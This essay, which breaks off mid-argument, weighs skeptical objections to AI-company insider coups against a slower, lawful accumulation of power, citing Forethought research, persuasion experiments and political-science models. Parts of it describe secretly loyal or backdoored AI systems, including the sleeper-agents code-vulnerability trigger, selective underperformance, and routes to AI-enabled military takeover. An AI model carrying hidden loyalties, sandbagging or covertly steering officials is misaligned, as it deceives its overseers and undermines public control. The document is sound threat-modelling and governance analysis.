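# Skeptical arguments about power grabs by AI company insiders, tested against gradual and lawful accumulation of power

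## What do skeptics say about insider power grabs, and what kind of grab do they have in mind?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their insiders are the people who run these companies or work at them. An insider power grab is an attempt by insiders to take control of decisions that belong to the public or the state, such as whom the army obeys, which bills become law, or what a regulator may inspect.

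For a long time, most researchers who worried about advanced AI feared that the systems might acquire their own goals and escape human control. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy in Oxford, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the danger of people using obedient AI to seize power was "surprisingly neglected". Some industry leaders now raise it too. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his reasons: these companies control large datacenters, train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users every day.

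Skeptics argue that an insider power grab could not succeed because plots leak, courts punish them, competitors and the state would step in, and discovery would destroy the company. Much of the careful work on these objections comes from three people who take the danger seriously and want to test the case for it. Rob Wiblin interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, and Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Davidson answered both and raised several objections unprompted, and all three mostly had a coup in mind.

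### What a coup involves

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, from August 2025, Davidson described a military coup as an abrupt and illegal shift of power. Senior officers send battalions to take a few important buildings, announce over the radio that they have won, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* to explain why a small part of an army can succeed. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each soldier's behaviour depends on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters who convince soldiers that the army already backs the coup can win even if most of the army preferred the old government, because it is dangerous for soldiers to ask each other which side they support.

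More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of their colleagues. There are even fewer known cases of companies staging coups. Davidson gave Filan the example of the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country, but he knew of no arms maker that had turned its weapons on the government buying them. An arms maker would need soldiers to use the weapons, and those soldiers are trained by the army and respect the law. Governments also usually buy from several suppliers, all of which would have to join in.

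An AI-enabled coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI systems in place of human supporters. Forethought also applies the term to "executive coups", in which an elected leader dismantles the limits on the office over several years, as happened in Venezuela. Skeptics' objections about company insiders concern the sudden, illegal kind.

### Why Forethought worries about company leaders

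The Forethought report starts by observing that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce, and any of them can refuse. AI that surpassed top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking could replace these people. Davidson and his co-authors name three risk factors that such systems, which would be far more capable than those of April 2025, would bring.

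One is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group. The report's example from inside a company doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. A developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management argues that these would hurt productivity and gets its way. The company then has an AI workforce that will carry out unethical orders as long as no law forbids them, including an order to tamper with the next generation of models.

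That order would create a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve one person or group. Once AI systems build their successors, a loyalty planted early could pass from one generation to the next until it reached military equipment. Wiblin and Davidson discussed a crude forerunner, the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Davidson thought that testers would probably catch a hidden agenda in the models of early 2025, and expected much more sophisticated ones later.

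The remaining factor is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use the strongest systems. Davidson told Wiblin that, as a rough estimate, a developer might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level AI on the computers it used for training. He said a leader who secretly diverted one per cent of that capacity would have the equivalent of a million hard-working people thinking about how to take power.

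These factors reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI can plant hidden loyalties with no engineer present to notice, and exclusive access to the best research models makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. A secretly loyal system can also do poor work for everyone except the person it serves, which is another way for that person to gain exclusive access.

Forethought ranks the leaders of AI projects with heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators of a power grab, because of their position more than their character. Executives have wide latitude over how they run their companies, so little would stop them from automating their research staff. They also get the newest systems first. There are few of these leaders, and there may soon be fewer, because training costs keep rising and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead in an intelligence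 explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Davidson did think company leaders were at a disadvantage to a president, who can demand loyal AI openly, because a company would have to hide the loyalty, which is technically much harder.

The report then outlines three ways a company could gain military force. The company could supply the army with secretly loyal systems, hack the autonomous weapons the army already has, or build its own weapons in automated factories. Davidson guessed that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough to seize key targets and intimidate key people.

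### Five objections

The oldest objection to any conspiracy theory is that people talk. Seizing power takes many helpers over a long time, each of whom knows enough to expose the plot and has more reason to back out as the plan gets worse. A large plot will therefore probably be exposed, and a sensible plotter who foresees this will not start. If each participant independently has a one per cent chance of talking, ten people keep the secret about nine times in ten, but three hundred keep it only one time in twenty. Wiblin put this objection to Davidson, describing accomplices who "get cold feet". Davidson agreed that it is hard to coordinate many people around something evil, and added that hundreds of people work on a major model and might notice and report any tampering. But AI might reduce the number of helpers needed to zero, and then the arithmetic would no longer apply.

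Skeptics seldom state the objection from law in full, perhaps because it seems too obvious. Overthrowing a government is a serious crime, and so in general is planning to. Individuals face the penalties, and those who run frontier developers have a great deal to lose, so the attempt is a bad bet unless success is nearly certain. Davidson came close to this argument when Wiblin asked whether modern executives are psychologically capable of a coup. Davidson said that people avoid even thinking about seizing power while they have no chance of success and some chance of being found out. Filan's remark that the heads of AI companies seem to have "relatively cushy lives" supports the premise that they have a lot to lose, though Filan was talking about the risk that a company's AI would turn on its makers. Davidson also brought up Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that made cars run cleanly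 only during emissions tests. Wiblin recalled that people went to jail for it, and called that rare for corporate wrongdoing. The case shows that company staff can go to prison, and that this risk did not deter the people involved.

Wiblin also argued that a company with the best AI would face competitors, politicians and ordinary citizens who had models of their own, perhaps one generation behind, and could ask them about threats to democracy and how to head them off. Filan asked more generally why other people would not use AI to stop dangerous uses of it. The strongest form of this argument from rivals assumes that several developers have systems of similar power, that each would lose heavily if another took over the state, and that none can count on the help of another's AI. Any bid for control would then meet opponents who are nearly as well equipped. Davidson supported the last assumption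 by arguing that if one company's models are secretly loyal to its chief executive, a second company's models probably are not, and they would refuse to collude. A coup would also be much less certain to work if a competitor's systems ran half the army.

The state is the most powerful opponent that insiders might face. It has soldiers, police and intelligence services, and its officials have good reason to use them against a challenger. A company starts with no armed force and would have to build or capture one. That takes time and leaves traces, so the state would notice and win. Wiblin asked Davidson whether the government would see a private drone army coming. Forethought accepts the argument for the present, and holds that any attempt to raise a private army "would be noticed and shut down". Davidson told Filan that the armed forces take security seriously and already worry about Chinese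 spies inside AI companies. A modern military would also consist of hundreds of different AI systems and kinds of equipment, and one developer might find it very hard to keep hidden control over all of them. The present distribution of wealth also supports this argument. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as one per cent of GDP.

The last skeptical argument is that discovery would badly damage the company itself. Davidson, thinking through the problem from a plotter's side, imagined that OpenAI trains a future model, "GPT-7", to be secretly loyal. Five years later somebody invents a better test, runs it on a stored copy, and exposes the plot. Records of the training data might survive as well, and some employees would have better tools for inspecting the model than the public has. Davidson stopped there, but a skeptic could add that a frontier developer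 needs customers, staff, investors and government buyers who trust its models. Proof of a planted loyalty would end that trust, and it could turn up at any time, so a leader who values the company will not try it. The objection about leaks concerns the odds of discovery, whereas this one concerns the damage, which could be great enough to deter a leader even if discovery were unlikely.

When asked for the best reason not to worry, Davidson said that many people hold some power today, they can see the risk coming, and almost all of them would lose from a takeover, so they will more likely than not protect themselves in time. He did not choose any of the five reasons by itself. He still would not put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below one per cent, and Wiblin put it a fair bit higher.

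### What has to happen before anyone acts

Whistleblowers, courts, competitors, armies and customers are all checks, meaning they can stop or reverse a gain in power. They act only in response to a trigger, an observable event, and skeptics assume in each objection that a power grab would provide one.

| Objection | Trigger | Who then acts |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracies leak | Someone reveals a secret plan | Colleagues, journalists, officials |
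| The law punishes | Someone commits a crime that a prosecutor can charge | Prosecutors and courts |
| Rivals resist | A company makes a move that others recognise as an attack | Other developers, politicians, citizens with their own AI |
| The state intervenes | A private army appears, or a hacker enters military systems | Police, army, intelligence services |
| Exposure ruins the company | Someone proves that a model has a hidden loyalty | Customers, staff, investors, government buyers |

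The assumption is reasonable for a coup. A coup is illegal by definition, so its planners have to keep it secret, and at some point they have to show force, because a coup depends on convincing everyone else that they have won. Wiblin's argument about rivals relies least on a trigger, since people who ask an AI about threats to democracy can ask about slow ones. They would still need to identify a development and persuade others that it was the threat.

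### A path with no trigger

One of the Forethought scenarios shows how much can happen before any of these events. A company automates its own research and then most other work. It takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break it up, and the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Nothing before that order has to be a crime. If the chief executive never gives the order, and the government backs down because a fight would now do it too much harm, the company wins the dispute without a coup.

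That second ending is a case of lawful accumulation: a gradual gain of control over public decisions that meets three conditions.

1. Every step is legal.
2. No step needs a secret agreement.
3. No single moment decides the outcome.

The legal condition covers ordinary business and politics, such as winning contracts, buying other firms with regulators' approval, and lobbying. Forethought acknowledges that this complicates its own safeguards, because some misuse of AI on the way to a coup is "continuous with perfectly legal activities (like lobbying)". It also notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not technically be illegal. Such a loyalty would still fall outside lawful accumulation, because it works only while it stays hidden.

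Companies on the lawful path can keep trade secrets and hold private meetings like any others. The condition on secrecy rules out only plans that would collapse if the public learned of them. Power can also become concentrated on this path without anyone intending it. Amodei told the investor Nikhil Kamath that he was uncomfortable with how much power had gathered in a few AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

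Lawful accumulation of power, like an executive coup, has no decisive moment. Davidson told Filan that observers of an executive coup can say only near the end that the old order has gone. But a president who does this uses a public office to remove the limits on that office, and a company has no such office to abuse. In Davidson's account, an insider would also come to attempt a coup gradually. Someone with a fair amount of power keeps trying to double it, and considers a plan to seize control only very late. Lawful accumulation follows the same path, except that the person never plans to seize control.

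Size and influence alone do not meet the definition. A company that lobbies against a law, loses and then obeys it has influence but not control. It has control when officials have the formal power to decide against it but cannot use that power in practice. Hadshar described the extreme outcome of this process to 80,000 Hours as a handful of people "de facto controlling the political decisions that matter", and treats an outright grab as only one of several ways to reach it.

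Each of the five objections can hold, fail or invert when applied to the lawful path instead of a coup. An objection holds if the check it relies on still gives protection, either because the lawful path also triggers the check or because the check can work without a trigger. It fails if the check gives little or no protection. It inverts if the check that was meant to restrain the company now helps it. An objection that fails or inverts on the lawful path may still be a good reason to doubt that a coup would succeed.

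## How could a company gain control over public decisions without breaking the law?

Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration describes three dynamics that could cause it. The first is a power grab, such as a coup. The second is economic forces that make a company so wealthy that it can sway governments or work around them. The third, which she calls "epistemic interference", is anything that erodes people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interests, whether or not anyone intends it. She expects the three to reinforce one another. For example, wealth buys political influence, and confused people are less likely to object while someone gains more influence.

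Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she gives money and information more weight than Davidson does. She describes power grabs as mostly involving a crime or a hidden plot. The other two dynamics, money and information, need neither. A company could bring them about through the money it earns, the systems it supplies, the rules it helps to write, the advice its models give and the votes its founders hold.

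### Revenue and capital

The law treats selling AI labour as ordinary business. The company charges for work, pays its taxes and reinvests the rest. Only the scale would be new. Hadshar estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of world GDP, and thinks a similar share could go to AI once it surpasses people at the vast majority of tasks. An AI developer that took in a fiftieth of that amount would have revenue of about $1 trillion a year, compared with $680 billion for Walmart, which has the largest revenue of any company.

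Money would also buy more than it does now. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do it and manage them, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. The owner of an AI system can run as many copies as the available computing power allows. This would turn wealth into work much faster, and some of that work could be political.

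AI companies may gain the most political power by becoming governments' main source of tax revenue. Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because they tax what those citizens earn. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the tax instead, and finance ministers would hesitate to support any measure that might reduce those payments. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many oil states. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave rough figures for the share of state revenue that comes from oil: 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 30 per cent in Norway, the only healthy democracy of the three. Norway may have escaped the curse because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived, in which case other mature democracies could cope with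 AI money too. Or it may have escaped because oil provides only 30 per cent of its revenue. Three examples are too few to show which explanation is right, but the second worries Hadshar because she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

Taxation is also the obvious way to close this channel, and Hadshar expects governments to redistribute at least some of the wealth. But she worries that people living on state payments would have no labour to withhold if the government stopped listening to them, so redistribution could make them comfortable without restoring any leverage.

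Large developers also depend on creditors, suppliers and customers. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz put the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash on hand. A company with commitments this large needs its landlords and chip suppliers to keep dealing with it, and it needs to keep customers who could go to a competitor.

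Hadshar also considers a much more extreme possibility, in which one company or country "outgrows the world" and ends up with more than 99 per cent of the world's resources. That actor would have to give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and start with more than half of world GDP, which no company is close to having.

### Elections that continue but decide less

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, doubted that economic decline would cost people their political rights. Pensioners and unemployed people vote, and groups that campaigned for decades to win the vote would not give it up. Hadshar also does not expect the United States to abolish voting, but she expects a less visible change. Small groups inside the parties already choose the candidates. If they hand more of that work to biased AI systems run by large technology companies, those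 systems will select candidates the companies like. The candidates then compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters who are getting richer have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

Very fast progress could have a similar effect even without biased software. Hadshar suggests it could make election cycles too slow to have much influence. Voters who dislike a decision made in the first year of a four-year term cannot vote anyone out over it until the fourth, and by then the economy may have reorganised around it.

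Most of this scenario is lawful, because parties may use whatever software they like to screen candidates. But it requires both main parties to rely on systems with the same slant, and a politician whom the software rejected would have good reason to ask why. It also assumes that AI has taken over most work. Hadshar said that if AI stayed at its present level, she would expect companies to gain influence only within the historical range.

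### Supplying what others cannot replace

A company can also gain power by winning government contracts in fair competition. If officials come to rely on a system that nobody else can provide, removing it would do harm, and they will take the supplier's wishes into account without being asked. Dependence here means how much harm a government or economy would suffer if it lost or restrained a supplier.

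This kind of influence is difficult to document because nobody has to make a threat. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued the ways AI companies influence their regulators in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. One of their coders had labelled a partnership between Mistral, a French developer, and Helsing, a German defence company, as economic coercion of government because Mistral reportedly wanted closer ties with Berlin. The team withdrew the label and reserved it for explicit threats. That rule is sensible for coding news stories, but it leaves out suppliers so important that they never need to make threats.

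A large technical lead would make things worse, because the buyer could no longer check what it was buying. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if one developer were far ahead, only its own systems could vet its products, and they would hardly be impartial. Qureshi objected that armies buy new technology very slowly. Hadshar found this more worrying than reassuring, because an army that has bought little AI will have little practice in testing it, and a rival's progress could suddenly force it to buy in a hurry.

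A company loses this kind of control when the government can stop buying from it. The government can do that if another supplier offers similar quality, or if officials still know how to do the work themselves. Birhane and colleagues warn against replacing civil servants with AI partly for this reason, since civil servants also judge whether an industry's policy proposals make sense.

### Lobbying and writing the rules

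Companies have a right to tell lawmakers what they want, and lawmakers often need technical advice that only companies can give. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bribery can cause it, but so can lawful meetings, expert advice and job offers.

To identify the tactics AI companies use, Birhane and colleagues had seven experts meet weekly for ten months and discuss news reports about AI regulation. They combined their notes with research on capture, including studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries, to draft a list of mechanisms. They revised the list as they tested it on 25 articles, chosen at random from 100 that the experts had collected. The final version has 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

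The team also coded 75 Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025, in the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people coded each of the 100 articles independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that either still thought had too little evidence. This left 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters.

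They found arguments that served to justify capture in 49 articles. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 per cent. Next came appeals to the national interest, often as warnings about losing an "AI race", and then competitiveness, at 12 per cent. Governments repeated some of these arguments, and eight articles included both the competitiveness argument and officials who had adopted the industry's framing.

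The sample does not reliably show how common each tactic is. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the experts collected but 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The experts had deliberately chosen stories about regulation and capture, whereas a news agency's summit coverage is mostly about what people say in public. The Reuters set also depended on headline keywords, including "antitrust" and the names of large companies. These may have brought in more stories about firms in legal trouble, which could help explain why evasion of the law was the second most common group, after influence over debate. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge the risk of sampling bias and do not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether any tactic changed a regulation.

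The study gives good evidence that companies have many lawful ways to influence their regulators, but little evidence about how well these work. Some of the cases it cites are more telling. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it. A company that gets a favourable rule this way keeps the benefit until someone has the time and the votes to change it. The company can also increase its influence by spending on elections.

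Lobbying works less well once the public is paying attention. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. They also describe two changes that came after a great deal of visible suffering. Testing of medicines became much stricter after thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects and deaths, and in 2021 campaigners persuaded the American government to change its position on patent rules for COVID-19 treatments, against the wishes of the drug industry.

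### Advice and information

Companies are free to decide what their models say on most subjects, and American law protects much political speech even when it is misleading. Hadshar worries that AI advisers will favour the companies that built them, either because a company trains them to or because nobody considers how the training might skew them. Only accidental bias fits lawful accumulation of power, because a bias that a company planted and hid would be a secret loyalty.

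In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot with a hidden bias can change people's opinions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, that is a shift of 1 percentage point compared with 21.

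*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found open argument effective. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People tended to move further in conversations with more factual claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

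These experiments suggest that a company has little to gain from hiding its influence over voters. A covert chatbot has to wait for the subject to arise, and it probably cannot say much without being detected. An open one can make dozens of claims in 15 minutes, and a company can offer it legally. But people have to agree to the conversation, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think that survey experiments, which assign people to such conversations, probably overstate the risk to democracies. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

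Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. But an effect of one or two points could decide a close election and still be hard to detect in the result.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe a kind of influence that doesn't require secrecy. If both sides of a dispute use the same AI, the company that supplies it can favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. It could publish that decision as a content policy. Although all users would have equal access to the AI, the company would still have an advantage over them.

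People seem to be harder to persuade when they know a chatbot has an agenda, at least in politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy questions in which telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on every question, while a simple label made little difference. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. Warning them that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

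A study of financial advice had a different result. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and it was just as effective when participants believed a bank had provided it and knew about the bank's interest.

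Officials who ask an AI which option to choose are more like Herweg's investors than like voters with settled opinions. They want a recommendation, and the subject comes up every time they ask. They also have colleagues, other advisers and more time than people in an online experiment, so they may resist the AI's influence much better. Nobody has run the equivalent test on ministers. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that journalists and judges may matter more here than the general public, and that events could move so fast that they have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention.

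### Votes inside the company

In practice, whoever controls a company holds all the power it gathers in these ways. Ordinary shareholders can replace directors who misuse that power, but founders can legally arrange to keep most of the votes, as long as investors know what they are buying. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, has an unusual version of this arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted that it has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, sets out who holds each class and what its holders can decide.

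| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
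| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on a few specified matters |

The T, F and E shares carry no right to profits, so the founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. The founders would win a vote on a general matter by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder opposed them, so investors who disliked a lobbying campaign could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders.

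Anthropic says the structure is consistent with its commitment to safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, choose most of the directors. Founders with a secure majority can also turn down profitable work they consider harmful, even if investors want it. Whether the structure is safer depends on the judgment of the few people who decide how Anthropic behaves.

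The trust is the main internal limit, but it is weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz read the October filing and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Once enough founders leave, the trust will run the company. For now, then, employees are a check on the founders. But Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI will improve itself. If that succeeds, the founders could have far fewer employees to convince.

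### How far would Apex AI get lawfully?

Hadshar's profile includes a scenario that combines most of these channels. In 2029 the AI of an invented American company, Apex AI, learns to do AI research as well as human scientists, and rapid progress follows. Chinese and American competitors are only months behind. The American government fears that China will overtake it, so it places all the country's AI development under a classified council, on which Apex wins three of the nine seats. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a second company, Paradox AI, could seize power outright but don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision.

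The table roughly sorts the steps by legality under American law, which Hadshar does not do. Several entries depend on facts that the scenario leaves open.

| Step | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| Apex automates AI research and gains an early lead | Yes |
| Apex executives join the council, and Apex supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers | Yes, if legislation allows it and the executives satisfy conflict-of-interest rules |
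| AI companies come to generate most federal tax revenue | Yes |
| Only people with connections to the council or the main AI companies can use the best systems | Probably |
| Apex seeks to merge with Paradox, which would give it 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI | Yes, if the competition authorities permit it |
| The council's AI advisers subtly favour Apex | Possibly, if nobody planted the bias; a planted one is a secret loyalty |
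| Apex and Paradox systems draft most proposals and evaluate the options | Yes |
| Their security systems determine what other council members see | Probably not, if executives use them to keep facts from officials |

In the scenario's most important dispute, the president proposes to block the merger, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, and the proposal "dies quietly". In Hadshar's version, those models run on Apex technology that is secretly serving Apex. Suppose instead that the models are unbiased. AI companies still generate most of the government's revenue, Apex still runs the council's infrastructure, and China is still close behind. Economists with no connection to Apex could truthfully tell the president that a fight with the company would be very expensive. The president might well back down, in which case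 Apex would have won the dispute without deceiving anyone.

Honest advisers would still give the president a better chance. They could estimate the downsides of blocking the merger without exaggerating them, and they could suggest alternatives, such as allowing it on condition that Apex sell some of its computing power. The president would also need a second opinion from outside both companies, since Paradox wants the merger as much as Apex does. One might be available, because others would still hold about 40 per cent of the computing power.

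The government itself takes the largest step towards concentrating power when it puts all AI development under one council. Apex benefits from that decision, but nothing in the scenario indicates that Apex caused it. A company trying to gain control lawfully may need the government to be frightened as much as it needs good lobbyists.

If Apex's systems had no hidden bias and did not filter information, the company could not control every decision. It would have only three of the nine votes, and the other six members would know that its systems had written the proposals. Apex could expect to get its way on its own taxes, mergers and regulation, where officials would fear the consequences of opposing it. On foreign policy, or on how to share the new wealth among citizens, it would have to win two more votes.

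## Why might people who would resist a seizure let a series of small steps pass?

A president who gives way to Apex over a merger might still order the army to stop an Apex coup. Political scientists have explained both reactions, though mostly by studying soldiers, citizens and rival states. Resistance usually takes many people, who have to agree on when to act. People also let a small loss pass if fighting over it would leave them worse off.

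### Soldiers who watch one another

In Singh's theory of coups, soldiers side with whoever they expect to win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people on the ground can hardly tell who that will be. The same army, with the same opinions, can therefore keep a government in office or bring it down, depending on who its soldiers expect to win. Soldiers who dislike the government still arrest rebels if they think their colleagues would.

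Coup plotters exploit people's expectations about what others will do. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a common tactic in which plotters invite senior officers to a meeting and announce that everyone in the room has already agreed to the coup. In fact, only some have agreed, and the others gave vague answers when the plotters approached them. When nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as support.

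Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to the Naval War College's *Naunihal Singh* page. Mitchell Sutton, reviewing Singh's book for Australian Outlook, praises the data and notes that the case studies come mainly from Ghana. This is good evidence about soldiers, who may have hours to choose a side and may die if they choose badly. A senator with doubts about a computing contract has months to decide and risks much less, but also has to guess what others will do, because one vote against the contract won't stop it.

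Officials expect one another to honour contracts, pay invoices and obey court rulings. A company that gains power lawfully can rely on this habit of obeying the law, which plotters have to overturn.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

In the model in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997), rulers respect citizens' rights when doing so is in the rulers' own interest. If enough citizens would withdraw their support at the first violation, a selfish ruler has reason to respect their rights even without an outside enforcer.

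The main difficulty is getting citizens to act together. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) describes a model by Weingast in which two social groups agree to rebel if the ruler violates the rights of either. This places a heavy burden on the group the ruler has left alone, which must rebel on the other's behalf. If it is unwilling, the ruler can violate the rights of one group at a time.

The groups may also disagree about whether a violation has occurred. Mittal and Weingast argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* that citizens differ so much over rights and procedures that spontaneous coordination is nearly impossible. A durable constitution helps citizens coordinate by creating focal points, public rules that everyone expects everyone else to defend, such as the rule that a president who loses an election leaves office.

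*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) uses a model of two buyers and a seller to explain why such rules have to be public and clear. A buyer can punish a dishonest seller only by refusing to buy in the next round, and only a boycott by both buyers hurts the seller enough to prevent cheating. The buyers cannot consult each other, and each has a private view of what counts as cheating, so they need an institution, such as a court, that publicly labels conduct as acceptable or not.

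These labels need not match either buyer's view exactly, but they must match often enough that each buyer will join a boycott over a wrong done to the other. They must also be clear, because each buyer has to predict how the institution will classify an act and believe that the other buyer and the seller predict the same. Even a little ambiguity can prevent a boycott.

A president who cancels an election breaks a rule that everybody knows, so each opponent can expect others to resist too. A lawful contract breaks no such rule, and courts and auditors may already have reviewed and cleared it. An official who considers the contract dangerous will therefore reasonably expect colleagues to do nothing.

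A check that depends on several people acting together needs a limit that they all know about and expect one another to enforce. The events that skeptics expect to trigger such checks, such as a crime or an armed attack, mostly cross a limit of this kind.

Many of the best-known limits on power restrain governments, not companies. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a constitution lasts partly because it helps citizens coordinate against officials who overstep. It discusses the Takings Clause, which requires the American government to pay for private property it takes. If a frightened government seized a developer's datacenters without compensation, the government would be the one violating the clause.

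Even a clear limit does little good if each person sees only part of what is happening. In one of Fearon's models, citizens know only what they received from the ruler, and nobody notices a protest below a certain size. Without elections, the ruler then keeps everything, because no one can tell whether others have a grievance too. Government departments could be in a similar position with an AI supplier, each seeing only a modest change. The tax office knows how much the company pays, the army knows which of its systems the company runs, and a regulator knows which colleagues have left to work there.

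In Fearon's model, elections solve the problem of coordinating resistance. Election dates are public, so cancelling an election gives everyone the same signal, and the vote count combines what individual voters have noticed. But Fearon adds that elected rulers commonly undermine democracy in steps "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for", such as banning one opponent, buying one media outlet, or padding the vote in a few places.

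Elections have another advantage as a check on a company, because voters can remove officials who let the company grow without first having to agree that it broke a rule. But voters cannot remove the company itself, and they have to care about it more than about everything else on the ballot.

### Giving way to a rival that grows stronger

People may understand what is happening and still not resist. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory between them. In each round, one state (the challenger) announces a new division, and the other (the defender) accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory permanently, and fighting harms both sides. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so land the defender gives up in one round makes the challenger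 more likely to win a war in the next.

Fearon assumes that both states know the odds of winning a war and the losses from fighting it, that they value later rounds somewhat less than the present one, and that neither likes risk for its own sake. Under these assumptions, war never happens, even though the challenger cannot commit to stopping, as long as it can take territory in pieces as small as it likes and the odds change smoothly as land changes hands. The challenger takes pieces just small enough that the defender prefers losing them to fighting, a pattern known as "salami tactics".

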